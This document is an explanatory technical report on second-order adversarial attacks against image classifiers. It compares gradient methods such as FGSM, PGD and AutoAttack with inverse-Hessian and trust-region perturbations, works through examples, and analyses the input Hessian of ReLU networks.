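# Second-order adversarial perturbations: what the inverse Hessian adds to the gradient

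## Gradients, curvature and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, chosen to make the model err. In the usual example, an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph, which looks the same to a person, but an image classifier mislabels it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this to GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, with changes no larger than the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

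Random noise of that size does little harm because its effects on the output mostly cancel, so the attacker has to compute the pattern. Most methods start from the gradient of the model's loss, which is the list of the loss's first derivatives, one for each input value. Training minimizes the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Second-order methods also use the curvature of the loss, which is how the gradient changes as the input moves. Some of them multiply the gradient by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives. Researchers study whether this extra information makes the attack stronger and how much more computation it takes.

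### The attacker's problem

Take a trained model with weights θ and one input x with correct label y. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

max L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The weights stay fixed, and only δ varies. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ, as measured by a chosen norm. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lists the reference budgets for pixel values between 0 and 1. They are 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L∞ for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, and 3.0 and 4/255 for the larger images of ImageNet. The L2 and L∞ budgets are far from equivalent. For example, a perturbation that moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2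 budget.

If the loss were exactly linear around x, with gradient g, a perturbation δ would raise it by g·δ. The best δ within the L∞ budget would move every input value by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, raising the loss by ε‖g‖₁. This step is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. In L2, the best step would be εg/‖g‖₂, raising the loss by ε‖g‖₂. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of the same kind, computing a fresh gradient at each new point and moving the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it.

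In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made PGD the reference attack. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found many separate maxima with very similar loss values. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture does not cover attacks that use second derivatives, which are the subject of this report.

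The same work gave adversarial training its standard form, which nests the attacker's maximisation of the loss inside the usual minimisation over weights. At every training step, an attack generates new adversarial examples, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried this with FGSM on handwritten digits, reducing the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

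Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. A weak attack makes this figure too high. In gradient masking, a model's gradients are zero, tiny or erratic, so gradient attacks fail even though adversarial perturbations exist. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found gradient masking even in conventionally trained networks, where a loss very close to zero leaves no usable gradient. Correcting for this lowered one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10%.

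In response to such inflated figures, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that sets its own step length, and each uses a different loss. The third, FAB, searches for the nearest misclassified point, and the fourth, Square Attack, queries the model without using gradients. None of the four uses the Hessian. Croce and Hein tested the ensemble on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

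AutoAttack is still the standard in 2026. Scionis and colleagues describe it as the basis of the ranking on RobustBench, the common benchmark for robust models, but object that it tests a single perturbation budget and doesn't show how far its result is from the true worst case. Their replacement matches or beats it on 12 of 13 held-out models in L2 and on 10 of 13 in L∞. The replacement draws entirely on iterative gradient methods, as do the leading attacks in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), which summarises a comparison of 102 attacks. A gap between two attacks may come from their code. In that comparison, the same APGD attack on CIFAR-10 scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, on a measure of closeness to the best known result.

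### The input Hessian

PGD corrects for the bending of the loss by taking short steps and looking again. A second-order method tries to describe the bending in advance, with one more term of the Taylor expansion:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

H is the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of input values. The sum of the last two terms is the quadratic model Q(δ), an estimate of how much the perturbation changes the loss.

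H is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and the quadratic model separates into independent one-dimensional problems along them. Moving a distance a along an eigenvector u with eigenvalue λ changes the loss by a(g·u) + ½λa². The eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. The loss bends upward if it is positive, bends downward if it is negative, and is almost straight if it is near zero.

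A one-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose the loss has slope 1 at two inputs, A and B, but its second derivative is +4 at A and −4 at B. A step of length t then changes the loss by t + 2t² at A and by t − 2t² at B. At t = 0.1 the increases are similar, 0.12 and 0.08. At t = 0.5 the loss has risen by 1.0 at A, but at B it has returned to its starting value after peaking 0.125 higher at t = 0.25. FGSM depends only on the slope, so with a budget of 0.5 it takes the full step at both inputs and overshoots the peak at B.

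In most of deep learning, "the Hessian" means the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, not the input. Results about one Hessian do not carry over to the other. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, computed the eigenvalues of the input Hessian at 100 test images and found that a few extra rounds of training on adversarial examples made them much smaller. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, found that the largest eigenvalues of the weight Hessian are instead much higher in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. A claim that robust models have a "flat" loss therefore needs to specify whether the loss is flat with respect to the input or the weights.

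### Working with H without writing it down

A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 input values, so H has 3,072² entries, or about 9.4 million. Storing them takes about 38 megabytes at 32-bit precision, which is inconvenient but feasible. For an ImageNet input with 150,528 values, H has about 22.7 billion entries and takes up about 90 gigabytes per image. Inverting a matrix of that size at each step of an attack is infeasible.

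Second-order attacks avoid the matrix by computing only its product with a chosen vector v. There are two ways to do this. Automatic differentiation, the machinery that computes gradients in the first place, gives the exact product: compute the gradient, take its dot product with v to get a single number, and differentiate that number with respect to the input while holding v fixed. The result is Hv. In theory this costs about as much as a gradient, to within a small factor, as Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues (2024), in *How to compute Hessian-vector products?*, point out. The other way is a finite difference,

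Hv ≈ (∇L(x + ηv) − ∇L(x)) / η,

which needs one extra gradient at a point a short distance η away.

The choice between exact differentiation and a finite difference matters for many networks. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so a network built from such units is piecewise linear. Within one piece, the second derivatives of its raw class scores are exactly zero, but a perturbation crosses many pieces. Lee and Chandrakasan found that an FGSM step of 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLU units on or off in a small CIFAR-10 network. Exact differentiation at x misses all of the resulting changes in slope. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues preferred the finite difference because, with a larger step η, it measures how the gradient varies across the neighbourhood an attacker can reach.

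The finite-difference formula also shows that PGD's gradients contain some information about curvature, even though PGD is called a first-order method. Each PGD step computes a gradient at a new point, and the difference between successive gradients is, up to scale, an estimate of a Hessian-vector product. If a second-order attack computes ten extra gradients to estimate curvature, a fair comparison runs PGD for ten more steps.

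Multiplying g by H repeatedly gives Hg, then H²g, and so on. The vectors g, Hg, H²g, …, Hᵏ⁻¹g span the Krylov subspace of order k, which takes one gradient and k − 1 products to compute. Applying H multiplies the component of g along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue λ, so every vector in the subspace is g with its components rescaled by some polynomial in λ of degree below k. The inverse-Hessian direction H⁻¹g rescales them by 1/λ instead. Approximating it therefore means finding a polynomial close to 1/λ at the eigenvalues where g has a sizeable component. If those eigenvalues are few and none is zero, a few products are enough.

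### When curvature should matter

For a perturbation of size ε along a unit direction u, the gradient contributes ε(g·u) and curvature contributes ½ε²(uᵀHu). Doubling ε doubles the first term and quadruples the second. The two are equal in size at ε = 2|g·u| / |uᵀHu|, which is 0.5 for the inputs A and B above. Well below that point, the gradient term accounts for nearly all of the change. Far above it, cubic and higher terms can be much larger than both, and the quadratic model becomes unreliable. Curvature is useful to an attacker somewhere in between, and experiments are needed to determine whether the standard budgets fall in that range.

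Large curvature is not sufficient either, because it improves the direction of an attack only if it favors a different direction from the gradient. Logistic regression, a linear classifier with weight vector w, has a curved loss, but its gradient and all of its curvature lie along w. The second-order term therefore doesn't change the best direction, and FGSM is exactly optimal in L∞, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted.

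Goodfellow and colleagues doubted that curvature was needed to explain adversarial examples. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε can shift the output by εmn, so thousands of invisible input changes can add up to a large change in the output. They argued that neural networks behave similarly because their designers chose nearly linear components to make training easier. Their main evidence was the success of FGSM.

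Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) base a more recent attack on this hypothesis in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*. A ReLU network is exactly linear very close to an input and highly nonlinear far from it. They claim that it is almost linear at the intermediate distances where the nearest adversarial examples lie. For a linear classifier, the easiest wrong class to reach is the one with the smallest ratio of score gap to gradient difference. MALT computes this ratio for the 100 most likely classes and runs APGD against the nine with the smallest ratios, whereas AutoAttack picks its nine targets by score alone.

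Melamed and colleagues report that, across nine robust models on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, MALT gives robust accuracies 0 to 0.07 points lower than AutoAttack's and runs 3.4 to 5.2 times faster. By their count, MALT needs 1,900 passes through the network per image and AutoAttack needs 9,727. Nearly all of the saving comes from leaving out FAB and Square Attack, which MALT can do without weakening the attack because it chooses its targets better.

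This is good evidence that a linear estimate can rank target classes, but weaker evidence that curvature is useless to an attacker, because MALT still relies on 100 steps of APGD, each with a new gradient, to reach the chosen class. Melamed and colleagues suggest that a second-order approximation might choose targets better.

All nine models were also robust, and near-linearity is most plausible in robust models. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared attacks on a CIFAR-10 network before and after adversarial fine-tuning, at an L∞ budget of 4/255. The original network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD, so a single linear step missed many of the adversarial examples that PGD found. After fine-tuning, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. Fine-tuning had removed much of the curvature, and with it most of the advantage of using more than the first gradient.

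Adversarial training does not always flatten the loss in this way. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi et al., 2026) studies a failure of training with only one-step attacks, in which accuracy under FGSM can rise above accuracy on clean images while accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero. By then, the loss around the training images has become strongly nonlinear, even along the FGSM direction.

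## What the inverse-Hessian direction maximises

An attacker who knows the gradient g and the Hessian H at an input can look for the perturbation that makes the quadratic model Q(δ) = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ as large as possible. The usual way to find a maximum is to set the derivative to zero. The derivative of Q with respect to δ is g + Hδ, so if H has an inverse, Q is flat at exactly one point:

δ = −H⁻¹g.

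This is the Newton step. The minus sign comes from moving g to the other side of the equation, and an attack that drops it moves in the opposite direction.

### Peak, valley or saddle

The signs of the eigenvalues of H determine whether the flat point is a maximum. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ be these eigenvalues, with unit eigenvectors u₁, …, uₙ, and let gᵢ = g·uᵢ be the component of the gradient along uᵢ. The Newton step has component −gᵢ/λᵢ along uᵢ, which changes Q by −gᵢ²/(2λᵢ). If λᵢ is negative, the change is a gain, because the parabola along uᵢ opens downward and the step goes to its peak. If λᵢ is positive, the parabola opens upward and the step goes to its lowest point.

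The one-dimensional inputs A and B from earlier show the two cases. The loss curves downward at B, and the Newton step of +0.25 reaches the peak. At A, where the loss curves upward, the step is −0.25 and ends at the bottom of the valley, lowering the loss by 0.125.

The Newton step −H⁻¹g maximises Q only if H is negative definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are negative. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the step minimises Q, so it is the worst perturbation of any size that the attacker could choose. If the signs are mixed, it is a saddle point. For example, with H = diag(10, −1) and g = (1, 1), the Newton step is (−0.1, 1), which lowers Q by 0.05 along the first axis and raises it by 0.5 along the second.

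All of this is already known in optimisation. In *Computational Problems and Methods*, a handbook chapter for econometricians that treats maximisation throughout, Quandt (1983) warns that Newton's method moves the search in the "wrong" direction if the Hessian is not negative definite.

For image classifiers, upward curvature is normal. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability*, cite a proof that H is positive semidefinite, so it has no downward curvature, at almost every input of a ReLU network with cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification. This is because the class scores are linear in the input within each linear piece of the network, and cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores. Negative eigenvalues can appear if the network has smooth activation functions, or if the attacker estimates H by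 a finite difference that spans several linear pieces.

The exact Hessian of a ReLU network's loss with respect to its input has no inverse. With ten classes, all of the curvature comes from the softmax, which turns ten scores into probabilities that sum to one, so at most nine of the 3,072 eigenvalues for a CIFAR-10 image are nonzero. An attack that divides by curvature must either use only the curved directions or first add a small constant to every eigenvalue.

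### The same direction with a plus sign

If H is positive definite, −H⁻¹g leads to the minimum of Q, so the attacker can follow +H⁻¹g instead. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022) base an attack on this direction in *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning*. They derive it by setting the derivative of Q to zero and leaving out the minus sign, and they call it the direction of maximising loss.

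Moving along +H⁻¹g raises the loss when every eigenvalue λᵢ of H is positive. The slope of Q in that direction, gᵀH⁻¹g = Σ gᵢ²/λᵢ, is then positive, and the upward curvature adds to the rise. When the eigenvalues have mixed signs, Q can fall instead. For example, if H = diag(10, −1) and g = (1, 1), the step +H⁻¹g = (0.1, −1) lowers Q by 1.35.

The direction of greatest increase depends on how distance is measured, and +H⁻¹g is that direction when the Hessian defines length. Suppose H is positive definite and the attacker may use any δ with δᵀHδ ≤ r². Substituting w = H^½δ turns this set into an ordinary ball of radius r and the linear gain g·δ into (H^−½g)·w. The best w in the ball lies along H^−½g, so the best δ lies along H⁻¹g. Similarly, in minimisation, −H⁻¹g is the direction of steepest descent when the Hessian defines length. This is a standard fact, which the lecture slides *Unconstrained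 minimization* list among the interpretations of the Newton step.

Within this set, +H⁻¹g maximises the whole of Q, not only its linear part. Q is convex, so its maximum lies on the surface of the set, where the second-order term is ½r² at every point.

The set δᵀHδ ≤ r² allows the smallest perturbations in the directions where curvature would raise the loss most. For H = diag(10, 1), it is an ellipse that extends r along the second axis but only 0.32r along the first. Perturbation budgets, by contrast, are balls or boxes whose shape does not depend on H.

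Dividing the gradient by the curvature makes sense when minimising the loss. In a valley that is steep in one direction and gentle in another, the floor is close in the steep direction and far away in the gentle one, so a short step in the first and a long step in the second reach it together. When maximising the loss, there is no reason to take short steps in the steep direction.

The maximum angle between +H⁻¹g and the gradient depends on the ratio of H's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. It is 55 degrees for a ratio of 10 and 86 degrees for a ratio of 1,000. The angle is always below 90 degrees, so an attack that takes many small steps along +H⁻¹g, recomputing the gradient each time, still increases the loss, but its success would not show that it does so faster than PGD.

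Econometricians faced the same choice in the 1960s, when they used Newton's method to maximise a likelihood at points where it curved upward. Quandt recounts that Greenstadt (1967) proposed replacing each eigenvalue of the Hessian with minus its absolute value, which makes the step +H⁻¹g when the Hessian is positive definite. Quandt objected that this correction may not be optimal, because it need not put the largest weight on the direction that curves upward, and preferred a method that does.

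### The best step within an L2 budget

That method comes from *Maximization by Quadratic Hill-Climbing* (Trotter, Quandt and Goldfeld, 1966). It maximises the quadratic approximation over a ball and does not require the function to be concave. Researchers in optimisation now call the ball a trust region because they trust the approximation inside it. For an attacker with an L2 budget, the natural radius is ε.

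If the best δ lies on the surface of the ball, the derivative of Q there has to point straight outward, because otherwise the attacker could raise Q by sliding along the surface. The derivative is therefore a multiple of δ itself. Writing λ ≥ 0 for the multiple gives g + Hδ = λδ, or

(λI − H)δ = g.

If the best δ lies inside the ball, the derivative is zero and the same equation holds with λ = 0.

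Sliding rules out only nearby improvements, and one more condition makes the maximum global. Geyer (2026), in *Trust Regions*, states the theorem for minimisation, following Nocedal and Wright's textbook. With the signs changed for an attacker, a perturbation δ within the budget maximises Q if and only if some λ satisfies the equation above and

- λ is at least as large as both 0 and λ₁, the top eigenvalue of H;
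- either λ = 0 or ‖δ‖ = ε.

A little algebra shows why these conditions are enough. If δ meets them and s is any other perturbation in the ball, then

Q(s) = Q(δ) − ½(s − δ)ᵀ(λI − H)(s − δ) − ½λ(ε² − ‖s‖²).

Since λ ≥ λ₁, the matrix λI − H has no negative eigenvalue, so neither of the subtracted terms can be negative and s cannot give a larger objective value than δ. The last term is zero when s is on the surface, and Lenders, Kirches and Potschka (2016), in *trlib*, use that case to prove the converse. If λ were smaller than λ₁, the middle term would increase the objective for some s on the surface, and δ would not be the maximiser.

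Along the eigenvectors, the solution is

δ = Σ gᵢ/(λ − λᵢ) uᵢ.

The gradient gives each component a weight of 1, and +H⁻¹g gives it 1/λᵢ, which falls as the curvature rises. The trust-region step gives it 1/(λ − λᵢ), which rises with curvature. When H is positive definite, +H⁻¹g therefore shifts weight, relative to the gradient, away from the high-curvature components that the best step favours.

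The length of δ shrinks steadily as λ grows, so apart from one exception described below, the attacker can find the right λ for a budget by a one-dimensional search. Two limits follow:

- **Tiny budgets.** A very short δ requires a very large λ. The denominators λ − λᵢ are then almost equal, and δ approaches εg/‖g‖, the ordinary L2 gradient step. Expanding the solution in powers of 1/λ gives (1/λ)(g + Hg/λ + H²g/λ² + …). The leading correction to the gradient is Hg, which takes one Hessian-vector product. It *multiplies* by the curvature where +H⁻¹g divides by it.
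- **Large budgets.** If λ₁ is positive, λ falls towards it and the weight on u₁ grows without limit, so the step turns towards the dominant eigenvector, with the sign that agrees with the gradient. If λ₁ is negative, λ instead reaches zero when ε equals the length of H⁻¹g. From there on, the best step is the Newton step −H⁻¹g, and the attacker leaves the rest of the budget unused.

The exception is what optimisers call the hard case, where g has no component along the dominant eigenvector u₁. Lowering λ towards λ₁ may then leave δ shorter than ε. If so, the best step sets λ = λ₁ and adds a multiple of u₁, with either sign, to bring the length up to ε. With H = diag(10, 1), g = (0, 1) and ε = 1, the best steps are (±0.994, 0.111), which raise Q by 5.06, while a step along the gradient raises it by 1.5. Neither the inverse Hessian nor the Krylov subspace can provide the missing component, because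 +H⁻¹g is also (0, 1) and the vectors g, Hg, H²g all lie on the second axis.

In the extreme case, g is zero. UW-Madison's *Lecture 24 trust region* (2025) gives the example of minimising x₁² − x₂² from the origin. Gradient descent and Newton's method both stay there, but the trust-region step moves the full radius along the second axis, in either direction. Geyer expects rounding error to keep a computer from meeting the hard case exactly. A nearly hard case is still difficult, because amplifying a tiny component takes many multiplications by H.

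Outside the hard case, nobody needs to form H or invert λI − H. Lenders and colleagues restrict Q to a Krylov subspace, where a tridiagonal matrix replaces H. They solve this smaller problem exactly and enlarge the subspace until the remaining error is small. *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) describes an adversarial attack of this kind.

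The perturbations above maximise Q, which only approximates the loss. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts bound the difference between the true worst-case loss and the loss at Q's maximiser by a sum of three terms, which involve the gradient, the Hessian and the third derivatives, but the first two terms are unnecessary. If the third derivative along every unit direction is at most M, then Q differs from the loss by at most Mε³/6 for any perturbation in the ball. The loss at Q's maximiser is therefore at most Mε³/3 below the true worst-case loss. This argument requires a smooth loss, but a ReLU network's gradient jumps at the border between two linear pieces.

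### A worked example

In this example, H = diag(10, 1), g = (1, 1) and ε = 1. The gradient has equal components along the two axes, but the loss curves upward ten times as strongly along the first. The table gives the change in Q for five directions, each scaled to length ε, for ε = 1 and for a smaller and a larger budget.

| Direction | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.169 | 4.16 | 289.1 |
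| +H⁻¹g | 0.115 | 1.64 | 65.4 |
| −H⁻¹g | −0.104 | −0.55 | 43.5 |
| Dominant eigenvector | 0.150 | 6.00 | 510.0 |
| Trust-region step | 0.175 | 6.05 | 510.1 |

At ε = 1, the equation for the trust-region step gives λ ≈ 11.005 and δ ≈ (0.995, 0.100). The direction +H⁻¹g, scaled to the same length, is (0.100, 0.995), which is nearly δ with its components swapped. Both lie about 39 degrees from the gradient, on opposite sides. The gradient step achieves 69% of the best possible increase, and +H⁻¹g achieves 27%.

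The Newton step −H⁻¹g lowers Q by 0.55 because it goes to the minimum. At ε = 10, a step in the same direction increases Q only because it is long enough to go past the minimum and end at a higher value than it started.

The dominant eigenvector is nearly optimal at ε = 1 but worse than the initial gradient at ε = 0.1, and the two perform equally well at about ε = 0.18. An attack would therefore do badly if it followed the dominant eigenvector at small budgets or the initial gradient at large ones.

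A first-order attacker can close most of the gap by computing one more gradient. At the end of the gradient step for ε = 1, the gradient is g + Hδ, about (8.07, 1.71). A step of length 1 from the original input in that direction raises Q by 5.99, compared with 6.05 for the trust-region step. As in PGD, the second gradient supplies curvature information that the first one lacks.

### Why the L∞ box is harder

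Under an L∞ budget each input value has its own limit, so the allowed perturbations form a box. If H has only downward curvature, maximising Q over this box is a convex problem that standard algorithms solve efficiently. The problem is no longer convex if H has upward curvature in any direction.

When one input value varies and the others stay fixed, Q traces an upward-opening parabola if the corresponding diagonal entry of H is positive, and a straight line if the entry is zero. In both cases, Q reaches its maximum within the limits at one end. If H has no negative diagonal entries, the attacker can therefore push the values to their limits one after another without lowering Q, and will finish at a corner of the box. *Treewidth and the complexity of box-constrained quadratic programs* (Del Pia and Khajavirad, 2026) uses the equivalent fact for minimisation. A positive semidefinite H has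 no negative diagonal entries, so for such an H some corner is always optimal.

FGSM also moves to a corner, the one that matches the signs of the gradient, but Q may be larger at another corner. Suppose g = (1, 0.5), ε = 1, and H is the positive definite matrix with 4 in both diagonal entries and −3 in both off-diagonal entries. FGSM gives (1, 1), where Q is 2.5, but Q is 7.5 at (1, −1). Moving the second value against its own gradient lowers the first-order term by 1, but its interaction with the first value adds 6. The signs of +H⁻¹g also give (1, 1). In this example, FGSM gives the wrong corner whenever ε is above 1/6.

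An attacker can try all four corners when the input has two values, but a CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² corners, a number with 925 digits. Finding the best corner is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for every case is unlikely. Such an algorithm would also solve a vast class of other problems that researchers believe have no fast solution. *Lecture Notes* (2019), from a course on optimisation for machine learning, sketches a proof based on maximum cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A convex version of the construction assigns one input value to each point and takes Q to be the sum of (δᵢ − δⱼ)² over all links. At a corner, a link between the groups contributes 4ε² and a link within a group contributes nothing, so the corner that maximises Q gives the best division.

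*On Exact and Inexact RLT and SDP-RLT Relaxations of Quadratic Programs* (2023) cites a proof that even approximating a local optimum is NP-hard in general. Hladík, Černý and Rada (2019) point out in *A new polynomially solvable class of quadratic optimization problems with box constraints* that one upward-curving direction is enough to make the problem NP-hard if many others curve downward.

Their own result is that if H has a fixed rank r, meaning r non-zero eigenvalues, the time needed grows only polynomially with the number of inputs n. This applies to the exact Hessian of a ten-class ReLU network, which has rank nine at most. But the method may have to solve on the order of n^(2r+1) linear programs, which is about 10⁶⁶ for n = 3,072 and r = 9.

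Sparsity in H can also make the problem tractable, but Del Pia and Khajavirad show that it does so only in narrow cases. They link two variables whenever the matching entry of H is non-zero. If the links form no loops, their algorithm finds the exact optimum in a number of operations proportional to n². The general problem is already NP-hard for networks of links that are only slightly more complex. An image classifier combines information from the whole picture, so its Hessian generally has non-zero entries for most pairs of pixels.

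Second-order methods for L∞ budgets therefore use approximations. *SOAR* (2020), a training method, replaces the L∞ box with the L2 ball that encloses it, which gives a loose upper bound on the worst case. An attacker can also search for a good corner of the box, with no guarantee that it is the best. NP-hardness does not mean that the problem is hard for typical images.

### When the inverse Hessian is the right tool

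Now suppose the curvature is reversed, with H = diag(−10, −1), the same g = (1, 1), and ε = 2. The Newton step −H⁻¹g is (0.1, 1). Its length is about 1.005, well within the budget, and it reaches the true maximum of Q, 0.55. The best step along the gradient has length 0.26 and gains only 0.18, because a longer step loses more by overshooting the peak along the first axis than it gains along the second. A gradient step that used the whole budget would lower Q by 8.2.

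Dividing by curvature is right here for the same reason as in minimisation. Each component peaks at a finite distance that is inversely proportional to its curvature. A budget of 0.5 is too small for the full Newton step, but a shortened step in the same direction still gains 0.411, close to the trust-region optimum of 0.420.

The Newton step is the best perturbation when H is negative definite, the step fits within the budget, and Q is accurate at that distance. An attacker is most likely to meet these conditions near a local peak of the loss inside the budget. In every other case, the best L2 perturbation involves the inverse of λI − H with a positive λ. The example with upward curvature shows that this shift by λ can reverse which components get the most weight.

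Plain gradient ascent adapts to both cases without knowing the sign of the curvature. After k steps of size s on the quadratic model, starting from zero and staying within the budget, the component along uᵢ is

gᵢ[(1 + sλᵢ)ᵏ − 1]/λᵢ.

For positive λᵢ this grows with each step, and grows fastest for the largest eigenvalue, so the perturbation turns towards the dominant eigenvector. For negative λᵢ and a small enough s, the power shrinks towards zero and leaves −gᵢ/λᵢ, the Newton step. A second-order method can be faster. In the example with downward curvature, gradient ascent with its best fixed step size needs 12 gradients to come within 1% of the maximum, while a Krylov method finds the maximum exactly with one gradient and two Hessian-vector products.

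## Inverse-Hessian attacks on ReLU networks, 2018

In *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) attacked two small image classifiers along +H⁻¹g. These attacks were less effective than following the gradient in each norm and on both datasets. Most of the paper is about large training batches and the weight Hessian, but they also prove a theorem about the input Hessian of ReLU networks that explains much of why the attacks were weak.

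### The Hessian of a ReLU classifier

The theorem covers networks of convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLU activations, ending in a softmax with cross-entropy loss. Let z be the vector of C class scores and p the vector of predicted probabilities. Let J be the Jacobian of the scores, whose k-th row is the gradient of score k with respect to the input. Let q be the probability of the correct class, so the loss is −log q, and e the vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The proof differentiates the loss twice.

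1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the scores is p − e. By the chain rule, the input gradient is g = Jᵀ(p − e).
2. The second derivative with respect to the scores is the matrix A = diag(p) − ppᵀ. It has pₖ(1 − pₖ) on the diagonal and −pⱼpₖ elsewhere.
3. Differentiating g with respect to the input gives two terms, H = JᵀAJ + Σ (pₖ − eₖ)∇²zₖ. The sum contains the curvature of the class scores themselves. Each score of a ReLU network is linear within a piece, so the sum is zero except on the borders between pieces, which take up no volume. Almost everywhere, then, H = JᵀAJ.
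4. For any vector v, vᵀAv = Σ pₖvₖ² − (Σ pₖvₖ)². This is the variance of vₖ when class k has probability pₖ, so it is never negative. Setting v = Jδ shows that δᵀHδ is never negative either, which makes H positive semidefinite.

Yao and colleagues derive the last step from the fact that each row of A sums to zero. The variance also shows that the loss curves upward along δ to the extent that δ changes the class scores at different rates. If δ raises all scores equally, the probabilities stay the same and the curvature is zero.

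The variance is zero only when all the vₖ are equal, because softmax probabilities are always positive. A therefore sends only multiples of the all-ones vector to zero, so its rank is C − 1. The rank of H is at most C − 1, one less than the bound that Yao and colleagues state. Tron and Fioresi (2024), in *Geometry of Singular Foliations and Learning Manifolds in ReLU Networks*, study JᵀAJ under the name "data information matrix". They measured a rank of 9 for a ten-class ReLU network trained on MNIST, a collection of 28×28 images of handwritten digits.

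A smooth function is convex if its Hessian is positive semidefinite everywhere. A ReLU network's loss is not smooth, and it can have peaks. Suppose a two-class network has one input x, and the wrong class's score exceeds the correct one's by x − 2·ReLU(x − 1). This margin rises to 1 at x = 1 and then falls. The loss curves upward on both sides of that point, yet it is 1.31 at x = 1 and 0.69 at x = 0 and x = 2. The peak is a kink, where the slope drops from +0.73 to −0.73.

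Yao and colleagues call the attacker's problem "saddle-free", though they note that the loss is not convex. The term is accurate within each linear piece of the network, but the kinks between pieces can form peaks and saddles that do not appear in the exact Hessian. In the example, the exact second derivative at x = 0.5 is +0.24, while a finite difference between the gradients at 0.5 and 1.5 gives −1.24.

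### How far the theorem extends

JᵀAJ is the Gauss-Newton matrix, a common approximation to the Hessian that leaves out the curvature of the scores. *Beyond Folklore* (2019) notes that it is exact for ReLU classifiers. It is also exact for any other network whose scores are piecewise linear, and Tron and Fioresi use this to extend their results to max-pooling and average-pooling layers.

For other networks, the sum in step 3 remains. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) apply the Gauss-Newton split to input curvature and argue that the sum is negligible when the network is nearly certain of the class in question. The sum's weights, pₖ − eₖ, are then close to zero.

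But the Gauss-Newton matrix JᵀAJ shrinks too. The absolute values of the weights add up to 2(1 − q), and the trace of A approaches the same value as q approaches 1. At q = 0.99 both are about 0.02. High confidence therefore shrinks both terms but does not make the sum small relative to JᵀAJ. An attack also tries to move the input to a point where q is no longer near 1.

A ten-class network on CIFAR-10 has at least 3,062 independent input directions, out of 3,072, in which no class score changes to first order. The Gauss-Newton matrix JᵀAJ is zero in those directions, so any curvature there comes from the sum, the other term of the Hessian, and can be positive or negative. Tron and Fioresi also measured a rank of 9 for networks with the smooth GELU and sigmoid activations, but that is the rank of JᵀAJ, not of the full Hessian.

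Even for ReLU networks, the formula holds only locally, because J changes from one linear piece to the next. Novelli, Tron and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Manifold Learning* that, for generic weights, the subspace spanned by the gradients of the predicted probabilities does not vary smoothly with the input. This subspace contains every direction in which H has curvature, so those directions can change as an attack crosses many pieces.

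### Dividing by a matrix that has no inverse

H has no inverse, but Hδ = g still has solutions because g lies in the range of H. Multiplying A by −e/q gives p − e, so the gradient g = Jᵀ(p − e) lies in the range of JᵀA, which is the same as the range of H = JᵀAJ. The shortest solution is H⁺g, where the pseudo-inverse H⁺ divides by the non-zero eigenvalues and discards the flat directions.

By the same calculation, +H⁺g lowers the correct class's score by exactly 1/q relative to every other class, provided the C − 1 gaps between the other classes' scores and the correct one have linearly independent gradients. It is the shortest perturbation that does so. The predicted probabilities affect its length but not its direction, so it closes a large gap as fast as a small one, whereas the gradient weights each of the other classes by its probability.

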